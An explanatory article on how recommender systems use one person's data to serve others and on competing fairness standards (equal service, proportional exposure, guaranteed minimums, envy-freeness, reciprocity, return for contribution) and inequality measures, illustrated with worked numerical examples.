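# Reciprocity and fairness in recommender systems: who benefits from whose data

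## How a recommender uses one person's data to serve another

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Netflix uses one to fill its home page, Spotify and YouTube to suggest songs and videos, and Amazon to suggest things to buy. Most of these systems learn from records of what many people have watched, bought, played or rated, and use those records to choose items for each person. If someone finishes an obscure film tonight, the record of that viewing may affect whether a stranger is shown the film next week. Researchers who study reciprocity ask whether the people who supply such data get back about as much as their data give to others. Those who study fairness in recommendation ask more broadly who gains and who loses among the users, the makers and sellers of the items, and the company that runs the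 system.

In *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for systems that recommend people to people, for instance on dating or job sites, where a match succeeds only if both sides accept it. That is a different subject from the one discussed here.

### What users, providers and the platform give and get

Users supply interactions, which are records of what they do with an item, such as rating, clicking, playing or buying it. In return they get help finding things they like. Providers (artists, authors, studios, sellers) supply the items and get exposure, the attention that comes from being shown, plus any sales or royalties that follow. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that they watch it. The platform runs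 the software and pools the data, and in return people use its service more. Netflix members watched about 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, put the share that came from recommendations at about 80%, though that figure appears to date from a 2015 paper.

In *Recommender Systems*, Resnick and Varian (1997) described systems in which people provide recommendations and software passes them on to suitable recipients. They warned that once users have set up a profile of their interests, they can easily free ride on other people's evaluations. At that time, contributing usually meant making the effort to rate something. Today, people contribute much of their data just by using a platform, which also learns from purchases, browsing and searches, so even a viewer who never rates anything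 contributes.

A person can still lose something by contributing an evaluation. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) pointed out in *The Market for Evaluations* that someone who tries a product and dislikes it loses what she spent on trying it, while her evaluation benefits others.

### Nearest neighbours

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. The developers of Tapestry, an early system, coined the name. *GroupLens* (1994), which describes a filter for online news articles, states the working assumption that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". Some recommenders need no data from other users. The radio service Pandora, for example, based its recommendations on trained analysts' scores of each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

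Take four invented users who have rated some of five films, from one star to five:

| | War film | Heist film | Space opera | Musical | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | ? | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Dev | 1 | ? | 2 | 5 | 4 |

A nearest-neighbour method predicts Ana's missing ratings from those of the people whose ratings are most like hers. On the films that both have rated, Ben's ratings differ from Ana's by 0 stars on average, Chloe's by 1 and Dev's by 4. The two nearest neighbours are therefore Ben and Chloe, who gave the space opera 5 and 4, so the forecast for Ana is 4.5. Only Ben has rated the documentary, and he gave it 2, so its forecast is 2 and the system recommends the space opera to Ana.

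When the data consist of likes, a recommender counts them instead of averaging ratings. In an example from *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), three users liked the same three films as Joe. All three also liked *Saving Private Ryan* and two liked *Dune*, so the system recommends *Saving Private Ryan* to Joe first and *Dune* second.

Ana's recommendation depends partly on Ben's data, though he has never heard of her. If he deletes his history, her two nearest neighbours become Chloe and Dev, her predicted rating for the space opera drops to 3, and the system may stop recommending the film to her.

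Dev is not among the two nearest neighbours of Ana, Ben or Chloe, so while all four stay, his ratings don't affect their forecasts. He still receives a forecast of 4.5 for the heist film, based on Chloe's and Ben's ratings. Sundararajan and Krichene (2023), in *Inflow, Outflow, and Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, use nearest neighbours to show how a method can make the exchange one-sided, with an outlier drawing on other people's data without influencing their forecasts. Dev may gain little, though, because the neighbours he borrows from have tastes quite unlike his.

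### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization replaces the search for similar people with an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each user and each item. Koren and colleagues describe embeddings of 20 to 100 numbers. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean. When Koren and colleagues factorized the ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, one dimension of the embeddings ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious drama with strong female leads.

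Write pᵤ for the embedding of user u and qᵢ for the embedding of item i. The predicted rating is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

r̂ᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ

Training looks for the embeddings that make the following sum, over all known ratings rᵤᵢ, as small as possible:

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²) ]

The first term is the squared error of each prediction. The second penalizes large numbers so that the model does not fit noise in a few ratings. The developer sets the strength of this penalty, λ.

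A common way to find the minimum is to go through the ratings one at a time. For each, the program computes the error eᵤᵢ = rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ and then nudges both embeddings by a small step γ:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(eᵤᵢ pᵤ − λqᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(eᵤᵢ qᵢ − λpᵤ)

One person's data help strangers entirely through these two update rules. Suppose that, partway through training, Ben's embedding is (2, 1) and the space opera's is (1.5, 0.5). The predicted rating for Ben is 3.5, his actual rating is 5, and the error is 1.5. With γ = 0.1, and λ = 0 for simplicity, the film's embedding moves to (1.8, 0.65) and Ben's to (2.225, 1.075). Ana, whose embedding is (2.2, 0.4), has done nothing, but her predicted rating for the space opera has risen from 3.5 to 4.22.

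As Sundararajan and Krichene observe, a rating updates only two embeddings, the user's and the item's. When Ben rates a film, the change to his embedding affects only his own predictions, but the change to the film's embedding affects everyone whom the system later scores on that film. In this kind of model, users therefore benefit from each other's ratings only through the item embeddings.

Leaving the penalty aside, Ben's rating shifts the forecast for another user v by γ · eᵤᵢ · (pᵤ · pᵥ). People whose embeddings resemble Ben's stand to benefit most, because their forecasts shift strongly toward his opinion. Forecasts for people with opposed embeddings shift the other way. A shift can also make a forecast worse, as Ben's rating does for Ana if she would actually give the space opera 2 stars. A user with unusual tastes may on balance degrade other people's recommendations.

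Ben's embedding does affect other people indirectly, because the model uses it to update every item he rates afterwards. Practical models also usually add terms for the general level of ratings. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, a critical user rates 0.3 stars below average, and *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film. The first estimate of his rating is therefore 3.9 stars, before any matching of tastes. Here again, all of the film's raters together determine a number, the 0.5, that is used in everyone's forecast.

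Both methods work poorly for new users, who have no history to base recommendations on. This is known as the cold start problem. Netflix asks new members to pick a few titles they like, and shows those who decline "a diverse and popular set". Popularity is based on what other members watched, so newcomers benefit from other people's data before they have supplied any viewing history of their own.

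A recommender also has trouble matching a new or obscure item to its audience, because too few people have supplied the data it needs to do so. This is one source of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more, and relevant niche items less, than users' tastes justify. Better algorithms only partly solve this. Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with the continually updated one, over 60 days and more than 8.5 million subscribers. The updates shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones but hardly changed viewing of the most niche titles, which, according to the researchers, still generate too little data.

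### Three sources of value

When Ana enjoys the space opera, part of the credit goes to her own history, from which the system learned what she likes. Sundararajan and Krichene call this self-influence. Part goes to other users, whose ratings shaped the film's embedding. Ana's inflow is the improvement that other people's data bring to her predictions, and her outflow is the improvement that her data bring to theirs. Reciprocity means that the two balance for each user. The rest of the credit goes to the people who made the film. Sundararajan and Krichene do not measure this part, and suggest that the flow through the model may dominate where content is cheap to create.

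The first two sources are hard to separate because a dot product needs both embeddings. Ana's history is of little use without item embeddings to compare it with, and even well-trained item embeddings cannot produce a personal recommendation for someone with no history.

Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million Netflix users in the United States, then simulated cruder recommenders. Engagement would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with a list of popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorization, which Netflix used a decade earlier. By this measure, the catalogue matters far more than the recommendations, since 84% of engagement would remain even if the home page were filled at random. People would still search and find something to watch among about 7,000 titles.

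A popularity list, which uses other people's data and nothing about the individual viewer, recovers only 4 of the 16 points. The other 12 require some combination of the viewer's own data, other people's data and better methods, and the simulation does not separate their contributions. Engagement is also the platform's measure of success, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users.

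### Scoring a list of recommendations

To say that somebody's data improved Ana's recommendations, one needs a score for them. Researchers commonly hide some of a user's interactions, train the model on the rest, and check whether the hidden items turn up in the recommendations. Suppose they hide three films that Ana watched and the model returns a list of five, with hidden films in positions 2 and 4:

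| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden film? | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Weight of the position | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Recall@5 is the share of the hidden films that appear among the five, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. It doesn't depend on their order. NDCG@5 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) does. It weights each hit by 1/log₂(position + 1), adds up the weights, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. Ana's hits are at positions 2 and 4, so their weights total 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. A perfect list would have all three films at the top, for a total of 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 0.50. Moving the same two films to positions 1 and 2 would raise it to 0.77 without changing recall.

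Under both scores, a film counts as a miss if Ana would have loved it but never came across it. The scores also don't always change in line with the squared error that matrix factorization minimizes. For example, data that improve the prediction of how much Ana will dislike musicals reduce her squared error but leave her top five unchanged. A study that measures benefit by prediction error may therefore find that a user's data contributed something when a study of recommendation lists would find no contribution.

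### Recommenders built on language models

Recommenders built on large language models can depend less on other users' data. A language model can combine general knowledge from its training text with an item's description to predict who might like a film that nobody has watched yet. *Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP* (2025) distinguishes between fine-tuning the language model to make recommendations itself and using it beforehand to turn titles and descriptions into embeddings for a simpler recommender. According to *RRCM* (2026), language-model recommenders often rely mainly on the user's own history and the text of the candidate items, and make little use of patterns across users.

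That independence reduces accuracy. A model may correctly infer that someone likes slow Scandinavian crime dramas but have little basis for choosing among the forty in a catalogue. *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026) raises this problem and uses data on popularity and on which items people buy together to choose among similar candidates. LLaRA and CoLLM instead feed a conventional recommender's embeddings into the language model, according to *Diffusion Language Model for Recommendation* (2026).

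Fine-tuning makes recommendations depend on other users' data again, because the training examples are their interactions. *Architecture is All You Need* (2025) warns that it can also erode the general knowledge that made the language model attractive. In matrix factorization, Ben's rating of the space opera directly changes other people's forecasts for that one film, whereas in a fine-tuned language model it changes weights that the system uses for every user and every item.

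## Deciding what counts as a fair exchange

To assess whether people benefit from a recommender as much as their data benefit others, an auditor must first decide what counts as a fair return. Researchers have proposed at least six standards, and a recommender can meet some and fail others. The standards differ in whom they protect and in whether they depend on who supplied the data.

### Fairness to users, to providers, or to both

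*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) sorts systems by who has a claim to fair treatment. A bank that recommends its own credit cards owes fairness only to consumers, Burke's term for the people who receive recommendations, because the bank itself supplies every item. On Kiva, a site where people lend money interest-free to small entrepreneurs, the lenders are in effect donors. If Kiva personalized its recommendations, the concern would therefore be how they spread the money among the partners who post loan requests. A rental site may owe fairness to both tenants and landlords. It should show minority applicants homes like those it shows white applicants, and refer good tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

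Scarcity also affects users and providers differently. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Personalization* that recommending a hit song to one listener takes nothing from another, though recommending a job to one applicant may create competition for the next. Exposure for providers is nearly always scarce, since two artists can't have the same place in a list. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also recall Aristotle's dictum that equals should be treated equally, which is hard to apply to personalization because a recommender assumes that its users are all different. An auditor applying the dictum has to say in what respect two users are equal, for example that they supplied equally useful data.

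### Equal service

The simplest standard is that a recommender should serve all users, or all groups of users, equally well. The case for it is strongest for protected groups, which the law shields from discrimination by race, sex, age and so on. Burke describes a job site where men click more optimistically on highly paid jobs. A recommender that learns from clicks would show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women, and a developer who looked only at predicted clicks would see nothing wrong.

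The usual objection to judging fairness by equality alone is that it allows levelling down, where a platform complies by worsening service for the people it serves well without benefiting anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted this strict egalitarianism by default and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

The problem is hard to avoid in recommendation because the best achievable service differs from person to person. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations for about 2,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm and 2,000 users of the film site MovieLens. Pushing the system toward equal satisfaction lowered total satisfaction by 10% on Last.fm (from 1,726 to 1,552) and by 5% on MovieLens. These percentages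 are rough because a model filled in most of the preferences that the simulations treated as true.

Egalitarians can grant that a levelled-down outcome is worse overall and still hold that it is better in one respect, equality. The levelling-down objection denies even that. The philosopher Brown, cited in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, wants supporters of the objection to explain what being better "in a respect" means. A more practical reply is that a platform can improve service for the worst-served groups without insisting on equality. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) argue that average service can look good while users with niche interests consistently do badly. When they optimized for the worst-served groups instead, the gaps between groups narrowed and overall service stayed competitive.

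### Exposure in proportion to relevance

For providers, a leading proposal is that an item's exposure should be proportional to its relevance, meaning how likely users are to want it. Singh and Joachims (2018) argue for this in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, using an example of six applicants for a software job. Relevance here is the share of employers who would find an applicant suitable. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so ranking by relevance puts all the men on top. Using NDCG's position weights, the men's exposure averages 0.71 and the women's 0.39, so a 4% difference in relevance produces a 45% difference in exposure. (The paper gives 30%, which seems to be the gap of 0.32 between the two averages.) Under proportional exposure, the women would get about 96% as much as the men.

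No single ranking can achieve this, because attention falls off steeply down the list however similar the applicants are. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore apply the rule to a whole series of rankings, over which this ratio should be the same for every item:

total attention received / total relevance

The system can rotate items of nearly equal relevance through the top places. Biega and colleagues justify their approach with equity theory from economics and psychology, which holds that what people get out should be proportional to what they put in. They use predicted relevance as the best available proxy for what an item deserves. They suggest giving items equal attention instead when the relevance scores are suspect or when the order should carry no meaning, as in a list of election candidates.

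But why should exposure be proportional to relevance, and not, say, to relevance squared? Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, find no principled justification for any such choice, even though Joachims had co-written the 2018 paper. They also show that an item can get its proportional share and still do worse than by chance. In their example, two items compete for the one visible place in two users' lists:

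| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to user 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Relevance to user 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.7 |

With two places to fill, the proportional shares are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B. With these shares, the platform serves users best by always showing A to user 1 and showing B to user 2 70% of the time. B then reaches 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 interested users on average. If the platform tossed a coin for each list, B would reach 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35.

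Defenders can answer that any rule based on merit has to define merit. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), that definition depends on one's worldview and idea of equal opportunity. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) loosened the rule so that it only stops more relevant items from getting more exposure than their merit warrants. Under that version, the platform may give B more than 0.7 but doesn't have to.

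The model may also underrate an item for which it has little data. The item will then get too little exposure even when exposure matches the relevance scores exactly.

### A guaranteed minimum

Saito and Joachims propose one form of guaranteed minimum, in which no item does worse than it would under random ranking. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) propose a minimum number of recommendations for every provider. They compare this to a minimum wage, which leaves incomes unequal but keeps anyone from starving. In their simulation of a conventional recommender on Last.fm data, the least-exposed half of the artists got only 11% of the exposure. Patro and colleagues still reject equal exposure as too harsh, because it could badly damage the recommendations and discourage providers from improving what they offer.

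The highest possible floor is the number of recommendations divided by the number of providers, rounded down. In the Last.fm data, 1,892 listeners get 20 recommendations each, so there are 37,840 to divide among 17,632 artists. The floor therefore can't exceed two, and guaranteeing every artist two would use 93% of the recommendations. That is close to equal exposure, so the comparison with a minimum wage only works for floors well below the maximum.

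The main objection to guaranteeing providers a minimum amount of exposure is that users get worse recommendations. Seputis and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 listeners, 10 artists and one recommendation per listener. It can guarantee each artist 100 listeners and still give everyone their first choice, and earlier research had concluded from such cases that platforms can be fair to providers without making users worse off. Across three datasets, Seputis and colleagues found this nearly true with one recommendation per user, but with ten, the highest guaranteed minimum cut users' utility by 15–25%. Platforms can set a lower minimum, and in the same simulations moderate minimums sometimes improved business results by moving exposure away from providers who already had plenty.

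*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), a longer treatment of FairRec, acknowledges that meeting the minimum is not enough if the recommendations are irrelevant. A minimum can also protect users directly, for example by requiring a recall of at least 0.10 for everyone. Somebody has to choose that minimum, and it permits gaps of any size above it. But it gives a platform no reason to worsen anyone's service for the sake of equality.

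### Freedom from envy

Do and colleagues propose a standard that avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. A recommender is fair if no user would be better off with someone else's recommendations. If uₘ(πₙ) is the satisfaction that user m would get from user n's recommendations, and ε is a small tolerance, the condition for every pair of users is:

uₘ(πₙ) ≤ uₘ(πₘ) + ε

Large differences between users are acceptable as long as they reflect differences in taste. A platform that gives each user the best possible recommendations always meets this standard, so the standard never requires making some users worse off just to make outcomes more equal. In the Last.fm simulation, pushing for equal satisfaction created envy in 61% of users.

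The weakness of freedom from envy as a standard is that uniformly mediocre service also meets it. When Do and colleagues shortened the embeddings to a single number, their recommender became a popularity list. Everyone got the same recommendations, so nobody had anything to envy. A person with rare tastes may also envy no one, because no other user's list would suit her better. Do and colleagues offer the standard as a complement to other checks. They also show that freedom from envy implies nearly optimal service if the users' lists together cover nearly everything that could be best for someone. That condition is least likely to hold for people with rare tastes.

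Freedom from envy can also conflict with proportional exposure. In an example from Do and colleagues, one user likes a single item in one category, with a score of 1.0, and two items in another, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Exposure proportional to relevance gives the second category 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of her recommendations, so her satisfaction is at most 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. A second user has the opposite tastes and sees the first user's favourite item 60% of the time. Each user would get 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 from the other's recommendations, so each envies the other.

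### Reciprocity

Unlike these standards, reciprocity takes account of who supplied the data. It requires each user's inflow to match that user's outflow. Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, score the match by the ratio of the two. They appeal to the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who described returning favours as a norm found across many ages and societies. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people follow basic laws only if they believe their fellow citizens can reasonably accept those laws. The appeal to Rawls suits recommenders better, because Ben never decided to do Ana a favour, but both live under the terms on which the platform pools their data.

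Reciprocity compares what each person gives with what that same person gets, so it permits any gap between people. Suppose Ana's data bring other users 10 units of improvement and their data bring her 10, while Ben gives 1 and gets 1. The exchange is perfectly reciprocal, although Ana gets ten times as much as Ben. Chloe, who gives 15 and gets 12, is out of balance but still gets twelve times as much as Ben. Harm can also be reciprocal, if a user's data worsen other people's predictions exactly as much as their data worsen hers.

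Sundararajan and Krichene accept this. They expect heavy users both to give and to get more, and do not offer reciprocity as a measure of equality. A harder problem is that people can fail the standard through no fault of their own. Someone who joins a system late benefits from everyone's earlier data but has little chance to contribute.

### Return for contribution

In *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, Zhang, Fang and Sun propose a standard they call contribution-performance fairness. Users who contribute about equally should get about equally good recommendations, and a group that contributes more should get recommendations at least as good, on average, as those of a group that contributes less. Unlike reciprocity, this standard compares users with one another and considers the overall quality of a user's recommendations, including the part that comes from the user's own history.

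Zhang and colleagues argue that equal service may limit what people get when their data is the most useful to the recommender, and so weaken their reason to supply it. They support this with a model of identical users who choose how much data to contribute. If 100 users supply one unit each, and the total quality of recommendations is the square root of the total data, that quality is 10. If one user, Ana, adds a second unit, it rises to about 10.05. Ana's share then grows by about 0.0005 if quality is divided equally, but by about 0.099 if it is divided in proportion to contribution. They prove that, under assumptions of this kind, proportional shares lead to more data and better recommendations overall.

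The argument has several weaknesses. Ana gains 0.099 although the total rises by only 0.05, so the other 99 users together lose 0.049. The model divides up quality as if it were money, but recommending a song Ana likes takes nothing from Ben. The result also doesn't show that users are better off after accounting for the effort or lost privacy that extra contributions involve. The method Zhang and colleagues use to train real recommenders encourages only the ordering of groups, not proportional shares.

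One objection is that the rule penalizes people who have little to give. Zhang and colleagues accept that people may contribute little because their account is new, their access is limited or they chose to protect their privacy, and say that this should not reduce their service below a reasonable minimum. They intend the rule to apply to voluntary feedback and to be used alongside protections for disadvantaged groups, and they do not regard their contribution score as a measure of what anyone is entitled to.

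### Three users, three systems

Suppose a platform can choose among three recommenders for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The invented figures show each user's recall, with the number of interactions as a proxy for contribution.

| | Interactions | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chloe | 200 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average recall | | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.20 |
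| Equal service | | fails | fails | passes |
| Floor of 0.10 | | passes | passes | passes |
| Return for contribution | | fails | passes | passes |

System 1 has the best average recall but breaks both parts of the contribution rule. Chloe supplied as much as Ana and gets half the recall, and the two of them average 0.225 while Ben, who supplied a quarter as much as either, gets 0.30. System 2 corrects this but lowers average recall by 5%. The lowest recall is 0.15 in both systems, so an auditor who looked only at the minimum and the average would see little difference between them. The main difference is that the person with the lowest recall is Chloe, who supplied 200 interactions, in System 1 and Ben, who supplied 50, in System 2.

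System 3 passes all three tests, because the contribution rule requires only that larger contributors do no worse. Its average is a fifth below that of system 1. Ana and Ben would each lose 0.10 so that Chloe could gain 0.05, which a platform might defend by pointing out that the worst-served person now gets 0.20. But a fourth system that gave everyone 0.15 would pass the same three tests, even though system 1 serves Chloe just as well and the other two twice as well. An auditor therefore needs to report the average alongside any of these verdicts. Equal service also doesn't depend on how many interactions each person supplied, so system 3 would still satisfy it if Ben had supplied all 450.

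The table doesn't contain enough information to check the other two user standards. Chloe envies Ana under system 1 only if Ana's recommendations would give Chloe a recall above 0.15, and finding that out would require testing them on Chloe. Checking reciprocity requires knowing how much of each person's recall comes from other people's data.

### Who should choose the standard

Singh and Joachims doubt that any one definition of a fair ranking suits every application. If they are right, someone has to choose a definition, and in practice the platform does. Burke wrote in 2017 that the system owner's utility is ultimately the one to maximize, and that fairness counts to the extent that the owner values it or the law requires it.

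Eight years later, Burke co-wrote *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), which argues that users, providers and others affected by a recommender should share that decision. They would help choose its goals, its metrics and the tests used to decide whether it goes live. The proposal draws on participatory design, which grew out of Scandinavian workers' campaigns for a say over technology in the workplace. Participation can range from consultation, where designers only ask for opinions, to co-production, where participants have an equal say in goals and outcomes. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that designers otherwise build in their own idea of what is good for people, and they expect users to have more trust in a system they helped shape.

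Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that recommendation metrics confuse even experienced designers, and that nobody can tell from one person's list whether providers are getting a fair share of exposure. They also acknowledge that a company can hold a single workshop and claim a mandate, which critics call participation-washing. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with small systems, such as one that an artists' collective commissions to help buyers find its members' work.

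Participants may also want incompatible things. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each voted for the system that gave them the highest recall, system 1 would win by two votes to one. Chloe, who supplied 200 interactions, would be outvoted and get the worst recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues want participants to work through such conflicts together, perhaps by ranking their goals, and say the details will depend on the application.

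## Measuring how well users and items are served

After choosing a standard of fairness, an auditor measures how well the recommender serves each user and how much exposure it gives each item. The auditor first groups users, for example by gender, age, country, activity or taste, and groups items by popularity or provider. The auditor then calculates an accuracy score for each user, such as recall or NDCG on hidden items, and an exposure total for each item. With NDCG's position weights, a song that comes first in 60 people's lists and third in 20 more has an exposure of 60 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 70. Finally, the auditor reports the gaps between group averages and the spread of scores among individuals. A single average over everyone shows neither, and mostly reflects the largest group.

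The way an auditor groups users can hide gaps in accuracy between them. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated an earlier study of how recommendation accuracy varies with age on Last.fm. The original age brackets were uneven, and some contained few people. When Neophytou and colleagues redrew them to hold roughly equal numbers of users, accuracy fell steadily with age, which the earlier study had not shown. As a control, they grouped users by the last digit of their user ID and found no significant differences, which suggests that their method doesn't create spurious gaps.

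The items hidden for testing are also a skewed sample of what people like. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, point out that people can only click on what a system shows them and tend to rate things they already like. Systems show popular items more, so these items are overrepresented among the hidden ones, and accuracy scores are probably too high for recommenders that favour them.

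### The Gini coefficient

The most common measure of spread is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large population has everything. For n amounts x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Suppose three artists have exposures of 70, 20 and 10. The pairwise differences are 50, 60 and 10. They add up to 120, which doubles to 240 because the formula counts each pair twice. The mean is 33.3, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 33.3 ≈ 600 and the Gini coefficient is 240 / 600 = 0.4. With three artists the coefficient can't exceed 0.67, so auditors should be careful about comparing very small groups with large ones.

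Exposures of 60, 40 and 0 also have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, even though the leading artist has lost a little exposure and the last artist has lost all of it.

### What the generalized entropy index adds

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, address this problem with the generalized entropy index, a family of measures from welfare economics. They first divide each provider's exposure by the number of items it supplies, so that a record label doesn't score higher merely for having more songs. They then divide by the average across providers, which gives a ratio sⱼ for provider j, and compute:

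GEI(α) = Σⱼ (sⱼ^α − 1) / (nα(α − 1))

The formula is undefined at α = 1 and α = 0, where the index instead becomes (1/n) Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ and (1/n) Σ ln(1/sⱼ), respectively. The index is 0 when all providers have equal exposure. The auditor chooses α. Low values make the index sensitive to providers who get very little exposure, and high values make it sensitive to concentration at the top.

| Exposures | Gini | GEI(1) | GEI(2) |
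|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 60, 40, 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The second row is more unequal with α = 1 because one artist gets nothing, while the first row is more unequal with α = 2 because one artist gets 70. Each α has its own scale, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

Such reversals also occur in real data. Li and colleagues compared eight methods for spreading exposure more fairly, tuned to have similar accuracy, on beer reviews, Amazon reviews of video games, and play records from the games platform Steam. On the beer data, with the conventional recommender LightGCN, FairRec, which guarantees items a minimum exposure, had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.81. But it did worse than another method with α = 2, scoring 13.1 against 8.0. FairRec would therefore suit an auditor worried about breweries that get almost no exposure, but not one worried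 about a few dominant breweries.

Results for α = 0 need particular caution. One method lowered the Gini coefficient for Amazon brands from 0.918 to 0.894 but raised GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2. GEI(0) uses the logarithm of exposure, which is undefined when a brand has none, so Li and colleagues add a trillionth of the average exposure to every brand. A brand with no exposure then adds about 27.6 to the sum, while a brand with a tenth of the average adds only 2.3. GEI(0) therefore most likely rose because more brands disappeared from the recommendations. The size of the rise depends on the choice of a trillionth, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

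The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, whereas the Gini coefficient generally leaves a remainder. The part between groups is the inequality that would be left if every provider had the average exposure of its group. Take the three artists with 70, 20 and 10, for whom GEI(2) is 0.31. Suppose a major label has signed the first and third, and the second is independent. The label's artists average 40, so the part between groups is the index for exposures of 40, 40 and 20:

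(1.2² + 1.2² + 0.6² − 3) / 6 = 0.04

The other 0.27 is inequality between the label's two artists. If the auditor instead groups the artists by experience, with the first as established and the other two as newcomers, giving each artist their group's average yields 70, 15 and 15. Inequality between groups is then 0.30 of the total 0.31. An auditor who compared only major-label and independent artists would find 13% of the inequality and might conclude that little was wrong.

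When Li and colleagues grouped providers by catalogue size, most of the inequality on Steam and in the beer data was within groups. When they grouped providers by how often people had interacted with their items, much more of it was between groups, especially on Steam. Past popularity therefore seems to explain exposure better than catalogue size does, though splitting inequality this way doesn't identify its causes. The study also provides little information about the smallest providers, because it merges all those with fewer than ten items into a single provider. In the beer data, this combines 614 breweries and leaves only 636 others.

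### Popularity bias and compression

Even a perfect recommender would give popular items more exposure than others, because more people want them. Popularity bias is the exposure they get beyond what that demand explains. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular fifth of items account for 86% of interactions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found that matrix factorization gave those items 99.7% of recommendation slots, with more than 63% of slots going to the most popular 0.6% of items.

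A more accurate model does not necessarily concentrate exposure this much. Li and colleagues also tested SASRec, which learns from the order in which people use items. It was more accurate than LightGCN on all three datasets and also spread exposure more evenly. On the Amazon data, SASRec's NDCG@20 was 0.060 against LightGCN's 0.022, and its Gini coefficient was 0.45 against 0.92.

Part of the excess comes from compression. A model that describes each user and item with a short embedding can't store every pattern in the data, and it keeps those that reduce its total error most. Suppose three users like songs A, B and C, and two others like D and E. Every like counts as 1 and every blank as 0:

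| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| User 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition writes any such table as a sum of layers. Each layer has one number for every user and every song. A layer's entry for a user and a song is the product of their two numbers and the layer's singular value, which measures how much of the table the layer accounts for. This table has two layers. In the first, users 1 to 3 and songs A to C each have the number 1/√3, all the others have 0, and the singular value is 3. The entry for user 1 and song A is then 3 × 1/√3 × 1/√3 = 1. In the second, users 4 and 5 and songs D and E each have 1/√2, all the others have 0, and the singular value is 2.

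A rank-one model, in which each embedding is a single number, can keep only one layer. Dropping a layer increases the total squared error by the square of its singular value, so dropping the first would add 9 and dropping the second would add 4. The model therefore keeps the first, predicting all nine of the majority's likes perfectly and zero for everything the minority likes. Yet the minority's tastes are as consistent as the majority's, and a model with two numbers per embedding would reproduce both exactly.

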